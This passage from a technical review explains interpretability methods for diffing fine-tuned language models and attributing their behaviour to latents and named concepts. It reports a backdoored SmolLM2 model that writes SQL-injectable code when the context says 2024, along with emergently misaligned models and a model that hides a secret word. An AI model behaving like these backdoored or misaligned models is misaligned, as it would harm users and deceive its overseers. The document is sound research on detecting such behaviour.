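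About 60% of those pairs were mostly active on different text, which makes them harder to classify. The two models represented the concept in the same way but used it in different contexts. A crosscoder gives each latent a single strength shared by both models, so it needs a separate latent when an old direction becomes active on new kinds of text. That latent has no direction in the reference model, so it looks just like a newly learned concept. Minder and colleagues list this as an unsolved limitation. It matters for emergent misalignment because fine-tuning there seems to strengthen personas the model already had.

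### Latent scaling

To identify the false cases, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. It takes a supposedly new latent and asks how much of its direction is present in the reference model anyway. The procedure finds the multiple β of the latent's contribution that best fits the reference activations, by minimising

Σ ‖β zⱼd′ⱼ − h‖²

over many tokens. It then finds β′ in the same way for the updated activations h′. The ratio ν = β/β′ is near 0 for a latent that exists only in the updated model and near 1 for one that is equally present in both. In the simple case where a concept is either absent or present at a fixed strength, β equals that strength multiplied by the share of the latent's active tokens on which the concept is present. The best β has an exact formula, so the test requires no further training.

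The same calculation can show which artefact is responsible. After complete shrinkage, the crosscoder fails to reconstruct the concept in the reference model, so fitting the latent to the reconstruction error gives a high ratio. After latent decoupling, other latents reconstruct the concept, so fitting the latent to the reconstruction gives a high ratio.

Minder and colleagues also tried a crosscoder that uses BatchTopK instead of the L1 penalty. For a batch of n tokens, BatchTopK keeps the nk strongest latent activations, weighted by the lengths of their directions, and sets the rest to zero. Training no longer penalizes length, which removes the cause of shrinkage. Splitting a concept between two latents now uses two of the nk places instead of one, which discourages decoupling.

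The comparison of the two designs covers five pairs of models. In the table, a latent counts as "new" if its relative norm is at least 0.9 and "false" if latent scaling gives it a ratio above 0.6.

| Models compared | L1: new latents | L1: false | BatchTopK: new latents | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 134 | 1 (0.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) | 97 | 13 (13.4%) |
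| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) | 17 | 2 (11.8%) |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical version | 246 | 235 (95.5%) | 0 | none to test |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after more training | 59 | 58 (98.3%) | 0 | none to test |

In the medical model, which is closest to the cases where people want to explain a behaviour shift, 235 of the 246 apparently new latents were false. An auditor reading that list would have spent nearly all the time on concepts the reference model already had. BatchTopK had no false positives in either specialised model, but only because it found no new latents at all, so its error rate there is undefined. It still contained some latents largely specific to the medical model. Latent scaling gave 13 of them a ratio below 0.2, compared with 7 for the L1 crosscoder, but none of the 13 passed the relative norm test.

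The quota also favours shared latents over those specific to one model. A shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces the total error by 1.2, so it is chosen over a latent that reduces the error by 1.0 in the updated model alone. When Minder and colleagues gave each model a separate quota, they found more latents that appeared new, but no increase in the number that were genuinely new.

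### Training on the difference

A simpler option is to train an ordinary SAE on the difference between the two activations, h′ − h. Everything the models have in common cancels, so all the latents can describe the change. This helps most when the change is small. If the change accounts for 1% of the variance in the activations, a crosscoder with no latents for it can still reconstruct about 99%, and training has little effect on the missing 1%. A difference SAE with no latents for the change would reconstruct nothing. However, subtraction discards the starting level. A concept that rises from 0 to 1 gives the same difference as one that rises from 2 to 3, so the SAE can't distinguish new concepts from amplified ones.

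In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) compared the two approaches on a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a small language model, on 5,000 pieces of database code. The code was safe when the context gave the year as 2023 and open to SQL injection, a common attack on databases, when it gave 2024. The change made up 0.6% to 5.3% of the activation variance, depending on the layer and the type of fine-tuning.

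Kumar then looked for the single latent that best separated 500 samples with the trigger from 2,000 without it. A latent counted as active on the 5% of samples where it was strongest, and its score was

F1 × (1 − false positive rate),

where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of active samples that contain the trigger) and recall (the share of trigger samples on which the latent is active). The best latent of the difference SAE scored between 0.39 and 0.40 at all four layers and for both types of fine-tuning. The crosscoder scored 0.02 or less in seven of the eight comparisons and 0.235 in the other, at the latest layer tested.

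The difference SAE's score of 0.40 is the highest possible under these rules. Five per cent of 2,500 samples is 125, so even a perfect latent has a recall of 125/500 = 0.25 and an F1 of 0.4.

The crosscoder's failure is harder to interpret. A latent active on a random 5% of the samples would score about 0.08, so a best score of 0.01 among 30,720 latents suggests that most of them weren't working. Kumar trained both dictionaries on only 250,000 tokens, whereas other crosscoder studies use 100 million or more. The crosscoder also had an L1 penalty, and Kumar acknowledges that BatchTopK might narrow the gap. The experiment supports using differences for small changes, especially with little training data, but it gives a poor estimate of their advantage over a well-trained crosscoder.

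### Delta-Crosscoder

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, combine the two ideas. They start with a BatchTopK crosscoder and reserve 80% of its latents for what differs between the models, leaving 20% for what they share. An additional loss term requires the reserved latents to predict the activation difference by themselves:

‖(h′ − h) − Σ zⱼ(d′ⱼ − dⱼ)‖², summed over the reserved latents only.

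Shared latents still help to reconstruct each model, but they cannot account for the difference between them. To make that difference larger, the researchers also generated contrasting text by having the reference model answer half of 200,000 general prompts and the updated model answer the other half. They then ran both models on all of this text, which made up about a tenth of the 200 million training tokens. By default, the rest included the fine-tuning data where it was available, although leaving it out had little effect in the two cases they checked.

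They tested the method on ten fine-tuned models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Six were emergently misaligned, two had learned false facts, one concealed the word "gold" in a guessing game, and one had acquired a preference for cats from number sequences. For each model, they took the three reserved latents with the most extreme relative norms, steered with them and read the passages that activated them most. The method succeeded on a model if at least one latent both affected the behaviour and had top-activating passages that matched it.

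Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten. A crosscoder that reserves some latents for shared concepts, a design from Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, succeeded on six. Two BatchTopK crosscoders with different quotas were each reported to have succeeded on four, though the written list for one includes five.

In the misaligned models, one latent controlled harmful answers and another refusals. Steering the original model with the harmful latent made it misaligned, while subtracting the latent from the fine-tuned model had a weaker effect in reducing misalignment. The latent from the model trained on bad medical advice often produced risky financial advice, so it seems to represent something broader than medicine. Results were weakest for the cat model. Steering the original model with its latent increased talk of animals in general, including dogs and dolphins, and the clearest link to the fine-tuning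 was that the passages that activated the latent most contained both cats and number sequences.

A method built to find differences might also find them where none exist. Kassem and colleagues checked this by comparing Llama 3.1 8B with an identical copy of itself. All the reserved latents had relative norms between 0.492 and 0.506, so none looked new. The method therefore reported no false differences here, but the test was easy because the activation difference between identical models is exactly zero. Fine-tuning on harmless data would be a harder test, since it produces real differences unrelated to misbehaviour.

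### Models with different architectures

Subtracting one model's activations from another's requires both sets to have the same format. A crosscoder can also compare unrelated models, because it has separate encoder and decoder directions for each model. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) made such a comparison in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, after aligning the text to account for differences in how the models split it into tokens. Their crosscoder divides the latents into a shared set and one exclusive set per model, and fixes the other model's decoder direction at zero for every exclusive latent.

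Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B with the Chinese model Qwen3 8B and found a Qwen latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Subtracting this latent made Qwen discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refuses to do, and adding it produced propaganda. The paper also found a Llama latent for American exceptionalism. The Qwen latent reappeared in all five training runs and the Llama latent in four.

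The relative norm can't confirm that a latent is exclusive, because every latent in an exclusive set has a zero direction in the other model by construction, even if its concept is actually shared. As an independent check, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, translated each latent's direction with it, steered both models and had a language model judge whether the effects matched. They found no counterpart for the political latents. This shows only that Llama has no equivalent direction that a linear map could find, so it may still have the concept of party loyalty. Jiralerspong and Bricken also report that the method can work poorly on a base model and its fine-tuned version, which is the usual comparison for a behaviour shift.

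### New latents and the behaviour

A low latent scaling ratio is good evidence that a representation is specific to the updated model, or at least that the updated model uses it on text where the reference model does not. It provides little evidence of what the representation does. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) ranks claims about features by strength, from being present in a network's activations to explaining its computation. The stronger claims require an intervention and a measured change in behaviour.

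Minder and colleagues intervened on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They added groups of latents to the base model's activations, passed the result through the later layers of the chat model, and measured the remaining gap between the resulting predictions and the chat model's normal predictions. They ranked the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms. On the opening tokens of a response, the top half closed 50% of the gap and the bottom half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, latent scaling identified the more important half, but relative norm did not.

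So new latents matter for the overall difference between a base model and a chat model. But over full responses, all the crosscoder's latents together closed only 59% of the gap, and the part of the activations that it did not reconstruct closed slightly more, so much of the relevant change was outside the dictionary.

The link is weaker for a particular behaviour. In most of Kassem and colleagues' ten models, only the top-ranked of the three latents had a systematic effect on the behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken found that most exclusive latents do not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, and recommend the method only for listing candidates to test by steering.

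A behaviour can also change without any new latent, as with latent C in the flattery example. A crosscoder trained at that layer would classify C as shared, because the change is in how the later layers respond to it.

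## Attributing completions to features with gradients

Finding a latent like C requires a measure of how each latent affects what the model writes. Dupre la Tour and Mossing estimate which latents in a prompt made a bad completion more likely relative to a good one.

### From an ablation to a formula

The derivation starts with one prompt, one completion C and one latent. It uses these quantities:

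- a is the activation at a middle layer on one token of the prompt.
- d is the latent's decoder direction, with length 1.
- a·d is the projection of the activation on that direction. Dupre la Tour and Mossing use it in place of the latent's activation, which lets them ignore the SAE's encoder.
- ā is the average activation over a large range of prompts, so ā·d is the usual size of the projection.
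- L is the log-loss on the completion, −log P(C | prompt). A lower loss means that the model is more likely to write C.
- g is the gradient of L with respect to a.

Suppose a researcher replaces a·d with ā·d and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. This is mean ablation, and it changes the loss by

ΔL = L(projection ā·d) − L(projection a·d).

If ΔL is positive, the completion becomes less likely when the latent returns to its usual level, so the latent was supporting the completion.

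A first-order Taylor expansion estimates ΔL from the slope, without a separate run for each latent. For a small step s, a function changes by about s times its slope. Here the step is ā·d − a·d, which equals −(a − ā)·d, and the slope of the loss along the latent's direction is g·d. Multiplying them gives the attribution:

ΔL ≈ δ = −(g·d)((a − ā)·d).

The minus sign is there because ablation takes away whatever the latent had above its usual level. Two factors determine the sign of δ, which gives four cases:

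| Projection | g·d | δ | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above average | Negative | Positive | The latent's presence makes the completion more likely |
| Above average | Positive | Negative | The latent's presence makes the completion less likely |
| Below average | Positive | Positive | The latent's absence makes the completion more likely |
| Below average | Negative | Negative | The latent's absence makes the completion less likely |

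A latent can get a positive attribution even when it is absent, which is easy to overlook. For example, a refusal latent opposes harmful answers whenever it is active, but it can get a positive attribution for a harmful answer on a prompt where it is weaker than usual.

The estimate is exact only if the slope stays constant between a·d and ā·d. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) compares gradient estimates with real ablations of single latents in four models. The estimate had the right sign for 91% to 97% of the ablations that had any effect.

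### The choice of baseline

The formula is a version of attribution patching, which Nanda proposed in *Attribution Patching* as a quick way to find candidates for more rigorous tests. Nanda takes the two activations from prompts that differ in one detail, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" and the same sentence with Mary giving the bag. Dupre la Tour and Mossing keep the sign of the score, whereas *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) ranks components by its absolute value, which mixes those that support an output with those that oppose it.

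They also replace the second prompt with an average, so any latent that is unusually strong or weak on this prompt can get credit, whereas a paired prompt limits credit to latents that respond to the altered detail. *Beyond Input Activations* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a baseline of zero in a method called GradSAE, which multiplies each latent's gradient by its full activation. A latent with an activation of 5 on every token would get credit for all 5 units under this baseline and none under the average.

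GradSAE also uses the latent activation that the SAE's encoder computes, whereas Dupre la Tour and Mossing use the projection. The two can differ because latent directions overlap. Suppose the model's activation vector is 3d₁, and another latent's direction d₂ has a dot product of 0.5 with d₁. The projection on d₂ is then 1.5, even if the encoder gives that latent an activation of zero. If 1.5 is above the usual projection, the inactive latent still gets an attribution. A latent may therefore rank near the top partly because its direction is similar to another latent's.

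### From one completion to a ranking

To rank latents by their link to a behaviour, Dupre la Tour and Mossing combine many attributions:

1. Find prompts that the model answers sometimes with the behaviour and sometimes without it, and sample both kinds of completion for each prompt.
2. Run the model on a prompt followed by the bad completion C. One backward pass gives the gradient g at every prompt token, and its dot products with the decoder directions give g·d for every latent.
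3. Compute δ for each latent at each prompt token and average over the tokens.
4. Do the same for the good completion C′ and subtract its attribution from that of C. The result is the latent's attribution difference (Δ-attribution) between the two completions.
5. Average the attribution differences over all pairs and sort the latents.
6. Steer with the latents at the top as a separate test of their effect.

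The researchers used 35 pairs for a model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information and 148 for a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. For each model, they kept the top 100 latents for steering.

For a small example of steps 2 to 4, take a latent whose projection on one prompt token is 2 units above average, so (a − ā)·d = 2. Suppose g·d is −0.4 for the bad completion and −0.1 for the good one. The attributions are

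- bad completion: −(−0.4)(2) = 0.8
- good completion: −(−0.1)(2) = 0.2

and the attribution difference is 0.6. According to the linear estimate, returning the latent to its usual level at that token would lower the log-probability of the bad completion by 0.8 and that of the good completion by 0.2. The bad completion would go from, say, equally likely to about 0.55 times as likely as the good one, since e^−0.6 ≈ 0.55.

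Because the two completions share the prompt's activations, the deviation (a − ā)·d is the same in both runs and only the gradient differs. Writing g and g′ for the gradients of the two losses, the subtraction gives

Δ-attribution = −((g − g′)·d)((a − ā)·d).

In the example, this is −(−0.3)(2) = 0.6. A latent still needs an unusual projection in the prompt to get a nonzero score. A latent that supports both completions equally, such as one for the language of the prompt, cancels out. The result is the same as attributing the logarithm of P(C)/P(C′) directly. Nanda's metric similarly subtracts the score of "John" from that of "Mary", so components that only signal that the next word should be a name have no effect on it.

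One pair of completions usually differs in many ways besides the behaviour. The bad answer might happen to be a list, for instance. Averaging over pairs reduces this noise, as in an invented case with two latents and three pairs:

| Latent | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostility | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Lists | 1.5 | −1.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

On the opening pair alone, the list latent would rank higher. Dupre la Tour and Mossing point out that this averaging is possible because a latent is the same direction for every token and prompt. Researchers have long used similar scores on raw inputs in image recognition, but there is no reason to average one pixel's score over unrelated photographs.

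But averaging removes only differences that vary from pair to pair. If the bad answers are nearly always shorter, a latent that makes short answers more likely will keep a high score however many pairs the researchers add. Choosing pairs of similar length and format would reduce this.

The method multiplies activations by gradients on each prompt and then averages the products. Averaging the activations and gradients separately before multiplying could give a very different answer. Suppose a latent's deviation is 10 on one prompt in ten and 0 on the rest, while g·d is −0.5 on that prompt and 0.1 on the others. The average attribution is 0.5, because only the prompt with the active latent contributes. The average deviation is 1 and the average gradient is 0.04, so multiplying the averages gives −0.04, which has the wrong sign.

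Guo and colleagues show that the gap between the two calculations is the covariance between a latent's activation and its gradient. For zero ablation, this covariance exceeded the product of the averages for a substantial share of the latents they examined. Sparse latents are especially prone to this because they are inactive on most tokens.

### What a single model and its prompts can reveal

The attributions cover only prompt tokens, so the method misses latents that become active during the completion. Suppose a model starts half its answers with "Honestly", and a sarcasm latent becomes active only after that word. The latent may be responsible for most of the harmful text that follows, but it stayed at its usual level throughout the prompt, so its attribution is close to zero. The method can still find latents that made the model likely to start with "Honestly", if there are any. Whether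 a particular answer starts with that word may also be mostly chance, because sampling is random.

Attributing to completion tokens as well would reveal the sarcasm latent. But C and C′ contain different words, so their activations differ, which would make it harder to distinguish latents that only respond to harmful words from latents that cause the model to produce them.

The procedure also needs both kinds of answer to each prompt. A prompt that the model answers badly every time provides no pairs, so the prompts on which fine-tuning had the strongest effect may drop out of the analysis.

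Using a single model lets a developer investigate a behaviour without a well-behaved earlier version for comparison. However, the ranking reflects what separates the model's good and bad completions, which may differ from what fine-tuning changed. For example, a latent that encourages flattery may have done so just as strongly in the reference model, but it would still get a high attribution difference in the updated model.

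A change can also go undetected because it is uniform. If fine-tuning raises a latent's projection from 0 to 2 on every token of every prompt, and the researchers compute ā from the updated model, then a·d and ā·d are both 2, so the deviation and the attribution are both 0. With ā from the reference model, the deviation would be 2, and the same gradients as before would give a difference of 0.6. This case is realistic because Minder and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning adds a nearly constant trace even on unrelated text. Their Activation Difference Lens is suited to finding this kind of change, which mean ablation within one model removes.

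Researchers could connect the ranking to fine-tuning by running the same pairs through the reference model and subtracting its attribution differences. But the completions would come from a different model than the one under study, which would make the attributions harder to interpret.

### Attribution and the gradient alone

Some methods rank features by the gradient and leave out the activation. For example, *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* starts from the direction in the residual stream that controls refusals and examines its gradient with respect to activations in early layers. On a prompt about hugging, the most influential feature it found was for sexual content.

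A gradient measures how much the output would change if a feature changed, which is different from how much the feature contributed. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with two investments. The capital after ten years is

1.05x₁ + 10x₂,

where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts invested. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into x₂. But if the investor put $100,000 into x₁ and $1,000 into x₂, the contributions to the final capital are $105,000 and $10,000, and the ranking reverses. For language models, *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) calls the gradient a measure of sensitivity and the product of gradient and input a measure of saliency.

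The same reversal can happen with latents. If g·d is −3 but the projection is at its usual level, the attribution is 0. The latent did not contribute to this completion, but adding a little of it would make the completion much more likely. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore recommend using the gradient to find latents to steer with and attribution to find the latents that caused a completion.

Guo and colleagues put both scores into one formula. An intervention makes some edit to the activation, and its effect on an output is approximately

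average of (edit · gradient).

The right score depends on the intervention whose effect it is meant to predict. Steering adds the same multiple of d on every prompt, so the ranking depends only on the average of g·d. In ablation, the edit depends on how active the latent was, so the product also includes the activation. Dupre la Tour and Mossing rank latents by an estimate for ablation and then test them by steering, so their test measures a slightly different quantity from their ranking. A latent that would steer the model strongly but was at its usual level in all the prompts can't appear on their list.

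Leaving out the gradient is also a problem. Shu and colleagues had Gemma 2 9B answer reading-comprehension questions, kept the ones it got right, and set groups of latents to zero. When they zeroed the ten latents with the highest average activation, 92% of the answers still matched exactly, compared with only 51% when they zeroed the ten with the highest product of gradient and activation. The test favours the product, because the product estimates the effect of setting a latent to zero, but it still shows that many of the most active latents contributed little to the answer.

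Shu and colleagues also tried to make the model answer a different question about the same passage by replacing its top latents with those from the other question. This worked at most 8% of the time when they chose latents by the product, and 4.6% when they chose them by activation. Latents that contributed to an answer in their original context were rarely enough to produce it in another.

Guo and colleagues explain why activations and outputs alone can't show which latents affect the output. If two latents are always active together but only one affects the later layers, both have exactly the same correlation with the output on ordinary text, however many examples the researchers collect. The gradient distinguishes them because it is zero for the latent that doesn't affect the later layers.

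### Why the model should write the completions

If attribution is meant to identify what caused a completion, the model under study should have produced that completion. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore sample both completions from that model (on-policy sampling) and suggest avoiding text written by a person or another model.

The log-loss gives a further reason. A model assigns each possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. If the completion's next token had probability p, the derivative of its loss with respect to its own logit is p − 1. This is −0.1 for a token with probability 0.9 and −0.999 for one with probability 0.001. The tokens the model was least likely to write therefore have the largest influence on the gradient at the output.

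In a completion by another author, the tokens that the model finds very unlikely may reflect style, such as an unfamiliar greeting or different punctuation. The latents with the highest attributions would then be those that help the model imitate the author, and pairing a bad completion from one author with a good one from another would partly compare the two authors. Sampling completions from the model makes very unlikely tokens rare, and makes each bad completion an actual instance of the behaviour that the researchers want to explain.

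### Attributing the difference between two models' predictions

With a reference model, researchers can attribute the difference between the two models' predictions instead of the difference between two completions. Jacob and Santiago tried this with the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B in a two-week project, *SAE on activation differences*. They trained a BatchTopK SAE with 18,000 latents on the difference between the models' activations at layer 13 of 26.

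They measured the difference in predictions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p(t) and q(t) are the probabilities that the base and chat models give to the next token t, the divergence is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(t) log(p(t)/q(t)),

summed over all possible tokens. It is zero when the predictions are identical and positive otherwise. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a position in a text where the KL divergence is large.
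2. For each latent direction v, add a small multiple λv to the base model's activation at layer 13 and calculate the derivative of the KL divergence with respect to λ.
3. Select the latent with the most negative derivative. Adding its direction moves the base model's prediction towards the chat model's prediction fastest.
4. Steer the base model with that latent to check that the gap really shrinks.

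The large divergence in step 1 is essential. Probabilities always sum to 1, so the derivative in step 2 simplifies to

Σ (rate of change of p(t)) × log(p(t)/q(t)).

If the models agree, every logarithm is zero and so is the derivative, whichever direction the researcher adds. For the same reason, when KL divergence compares a model with its own unaltered output, linear attribution gives a gradient estimate of zero for every feature, regardless of the feature's true effect. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) therefore measures this divergence with real ablations.

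In one of Jacob and Santiago's examples, the user's inappropriate prompt included a phrase to translate. At one position, the base model gave an opening quotation mark a probability of 0.99, while the chat model's response continued with "you". The base model translated the phrase 92% of the time when it continued from the quotation mark, compared with 71% when it continued from "you". Steering the base model with the selected latent raised its probability of "you" to 0.9 and halved the KL divergence.

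Jacob and Santiago also summed the divergence over whole responses to prompts of one kind. For prompts that asked the model to play a character, the latent with the most negative total appeared to control roleplay. Subtracting it removed the roleplay from the chat model's responses, and adding it made the model accept a bizarre request it had refused. For unanswerable questions, the same method found a latent that made the model express uncertainty even when a question had a definite answer. They demonstrated these effects on selected prompts without measuring success rates, and they describe their findings as preliminary.

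The derivatives can also be used in reverse, to find out what a given latent does. Jacob and Santiago collected the positions where a latent was among the three with the most negative derivatives, and listed the tokens that the chat model had made more or less likely there. For one latent, "concerns" appeared repeatedly among the tokens made less likely. To test whether the latent suppresses this word, they built a hybrid from the base model's layers up to layer 13 and the chat model's later layers. In a reply offering help with "any questions", the hybrid continued with "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 samples. Steering with the latent reduced this to 2%. The passages that activate the latent most strongly might not have revealed this role, because they show where it is active, not which words it suppresses.

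Jacob and Santiago score each latent by the gradient alone, without multiplying it by the latent's strength at the chosen position, although they call the score an attribution. The score therefore finds directions that could close the gap between the predictions. Suppose latent X has a derivative of −0.5 and a strength of 0.1, while latent Y has a derivative of −0.2 and a strength of 3. The procedure selects X. Multiplying by strength gives −0.05 for X and −0.6 for Y, so Y accounts for far more of the difference that chat training actually made at this position.

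The KL variant does not require researchers to sort completions into good and bad, so it can reveal changes they were not looking for. But it includes every change in the predictions unless the researchers choose prompts that isolate one behaviour. Jacob and Santiago found that base and chat models differ in too many ways for this to work cleanly, and suggested comparing checkpoints closer together in training.

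This variant also can't find latent C, because a difference SAE has nothing to learn from when the activations at its layer stay the same. The hybrid model can be used to detect such a change because it shares its early layers with the base model, so any difference between their predictions comes from the layers after layer 13.

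## Attributing behaviour to named concepts

Researchers usually name an SAE latent only after training has found its direction. In concept attribution, they instead start with a concept that people already understand, obtain a direction for it, and measure how that direction affects the output.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced an influential early version for image classifiers in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2018). To get a direction for stripes, for example, a researcher collects striped pictures and random pictures, records the activations that both produce at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The concept activation vector v is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped pictures. If f(h) is the score that the later layers give to "zebra" for an activation h, the sensitivity of the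 score to stripes is

∇f(h)·v.

A summary score is the share of zebra pictures for which this number is positive. Like the gradient scores for latents, it measures sensitivity, not contribution. The direction v also depends on the examples, so if most of the striped pictures show animals, v will partly represent animals.

### Concepts as part of the model

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at the company Guide Labs object that such methods approximate a representation that nobody designed to be taken apart. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), they describe Steerling-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters that they trained from scratch with named concepts in its computation. As a diffusion language model, it fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64 instead of always writing the next token.

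The concepts enter at the very end. A concept module sits between the last transformer layer and the output head, which converts activations into logits. For each token position, it splits the activation h into three parts:

h = Σ kᵢKᵢ + Σ uⱼUⱼ + ε.

- The opening sum covers 33,732 known concepts, which had names before training began. Each has a learned direction Kᵢ and a strength kᵢ between 0 and 1, which a small network computes from h.
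- The middle sum covers about three times as many discovered concepts, which the model learned without labels. People have to name these afterwards. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) gives British spelling and typing errors as examples.
- The residual ε is whatever remains of h.

The output head is linear. It has a fixed vector W_y for each token y in the vocabulary, and the token's logit is the dot product of that vector with h. The logit therefore splits in the same way:

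logit of y = Σ kᵢ(Kᵢ·W_y) + Σ uⱼ(Uⱼ·W_y) + ε·W_y.

Known concept i contributes kᵢ(Kᵢ·W_y) to the logit, where kᵢ is the concept's strength. If kᵢ is 0.5 and Kᵢ·W_y is 4, setting kᵢ to zero while holding everything else fixed lowers the logit by exactly 2. Gradient attribution for SAE latents can only estimate this effect, because many nonlinear layers lie between the latent and the output.

Changing the prompt doesn't change the weights, so the slope Kᵢ·W_y for a given token stays the same. Any change in the concept's contribution to that token must come from its strength. A prompt change therefore can't produce a case here like latent C in the flattery example, whose effect tripled while its activation stayed the same. Because the module is placed so late, however, the contributions don't show why earlier layers made a concept strong.

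A large contribution can also have no effect. A concept that adds 2 to the logit of every token contributes 2 to whichever token the model chooses, but removing it would not change any token's probability. Taking the difference between the concept's contributions to two competing tokens cancels the shared amount, as it does for pairs of completions.

### How much the residual carries

The split is exact because Madsen and colleagues define the residual as h minus the other two parts. The three parts would add up to h even if all the concept directions were random. Barbiero (2026), in *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures*, accordingly describes Steerling as a residual model. The explanation is only useful if the residual is small and the concepts match their names.

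Madsen and colleagues measure the residual by adding up the absolute sizes of the three terms in the logit and calculating the share that belongs to known and discovered concepts together. This share was 85.1% after pre-training, 87.6% after a further training stage and 89.3% after instruction training, which leaves between 11% and 15% for the residual. The software page from Guide Labs calls the residual a "small correction term", which seems to understate its size. The researchers kept it because the model's abilities suffered when they tried a version without it.

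The metric can also understate the residual's importance, because it ignores cancellation. Suppose the known concepts contribute 5 to a logit, the discovered ones −4 and the residual 1. The concepts' share is 9/10, but the residual contributes half of the total logit of 2. The metric also combines known and discovered concepts, so it does not give the share that belongs to concepts with names from the library.

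### Building the library

No suitable list of concepts existed, so Madsen and colleagues built one from text similar to the model's training data:

1. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million passages, mostly of a paragraph or so.
2. A language model tagged each passage with its topics, purpose and style, producing about 14 million different tags.
3. They grouped the tags into 80,000 clusters by similarity of meaning and discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones.
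4. The language model named and described each remaining cluster, and the researchers merged near-duplicates.

This left about 33,600 concepts. The researchers added about 80 labels for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups and 8 related to alignment. They then trained a smaller model to label all 11 billion passages in the pre-training data, and trained Steerling to predict these labels as well as the text.

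A label indicates that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, without specifying the tokens. If k₁, k₂ and so on are a concept's strengths on the tokens of a passage, training compares the label with

1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…,

which is close to 1 as soon as the concept is strong on a single token. The labels thus leave the model free to choose where in the passage a concept becomes active, and the contributions to individual tokens inherit that freedom.

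The names did fairly well with human readers. Madsen and colleagues showed people the words most strongly associated with each of 100 concepts, and in 55% of responses, people judged that the words formed a recognisable concept. For 34 of the concepts, people then rated possible names without knowing where the names came from. The library's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people averaged 3.50. But these studies tested the names against labelled text, not against what Steerling's directions do. A language model separately compared each sampled concept's name with the tokens that its direction promotes most, and gave an average rating of about 3.8 out of 5.

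A direction can also encode more than its name suggests. Madsen and colleagues call this concept leakage and give the hypothetical example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. Its contribution to the logit would still be numerically correct, but a reader would misunderstand what produced it. Training partly on the correct labels instead of the model's own predictions is meant to limit this leakage.

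### Confident examples in a medical prompt

Ciaperoni and colleagues used Steerling-8B to explain two behaviour shifts caused by in-context learning, where examples in the prompt change how a model answers. Both experiments used the same 45 medical prompts, which covered diagnosis, triage, medication, risks to children and self-diagnosis. The model answered each prompt once without examples and once with them.

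In the main experiment, the researchers added three short questions with confident answers. One described a headache and tiredness and asked what the illness was. The answer began, "You most likely have a minor viral infection," and recommended rest and fluids. To measure overconfidence, the researchers counted how often each response used any of ten expressions, including "you most likely have", "definitely" and "certainly". The average rose by 0.56 per response, above their threshold of 0.4, so they classed the change as a behaviour shift.

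They then computed each concept's contribution to the logit of every token in the response, combined these over the response and normalised the results into shares. The change for concept k on one prompt is

ΔCₖ = Cₖ(with examples) − Cₖ(without examples),

where Cₖ is its share of the total. In the terms used earlier, this is an attribution difference between two prompt conditions for a single model. The researchers ranked the known concepts by the average size of the change over the 45 prompts.

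Some of the largest changes involved medical concepts, including "Preventive medical strategies", "Lumbar spine health issues" and "Eye health and diseases". The researchers also report decreases in what they call precaution-oriented concepts, giving "Public sector governance strategies" as an example. The changes were largest on prompts about risky decisions, such as medication doses and urgent triage, and smaller on harmless lifestyle questions.

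### Procedural examples with no medical content

The other experiment tested whether examples from unrelated subjects could also change medical answers. Ciaperoni and colleagues gave the model ten examples of step-by-step answers to everyday tasks, such as debugging code, planning a project and cleaning data. This time they counted cautionary expressions, including "I cannot", "not medical advice", "consult" and "professional". The model used an average of 0.49 more of these per response, even though the examples contained no medical disclaimers.

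The concepts that changed most were mainly about procedure and communication, including "Enhancing procedural operations", "Effective information exchange strategies" and "Sentence construction strategies". These are much more clearly related to the intervention than lumbar spines are to overconfidence, and they suggest that the concept shares respond to the style of a prompt. It is harder to tell whether the procedural concepts had anything to do with the disclaimers.

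### Why the shifted concepts may not explain the behaviour

Both experiments measure behaviour by counting keywords. An increase of 0.56 per response over 45 responses is about 25 extra expressions, and the researchers report no significance test for either experiment. One of the ten confident expressions, "you most likely have", appears word for word in an example they put in the prompt, so the model could raise its score by copying that phrase without becoming more confident in its diagnoses. In the disclaimer test, "consult a medical professional" contains two of the listed expressions, so adding it to every fourth response would account for the whole increase. A count per response also tends to rise when responses get longer, and step-by-step examples might well make them longer.

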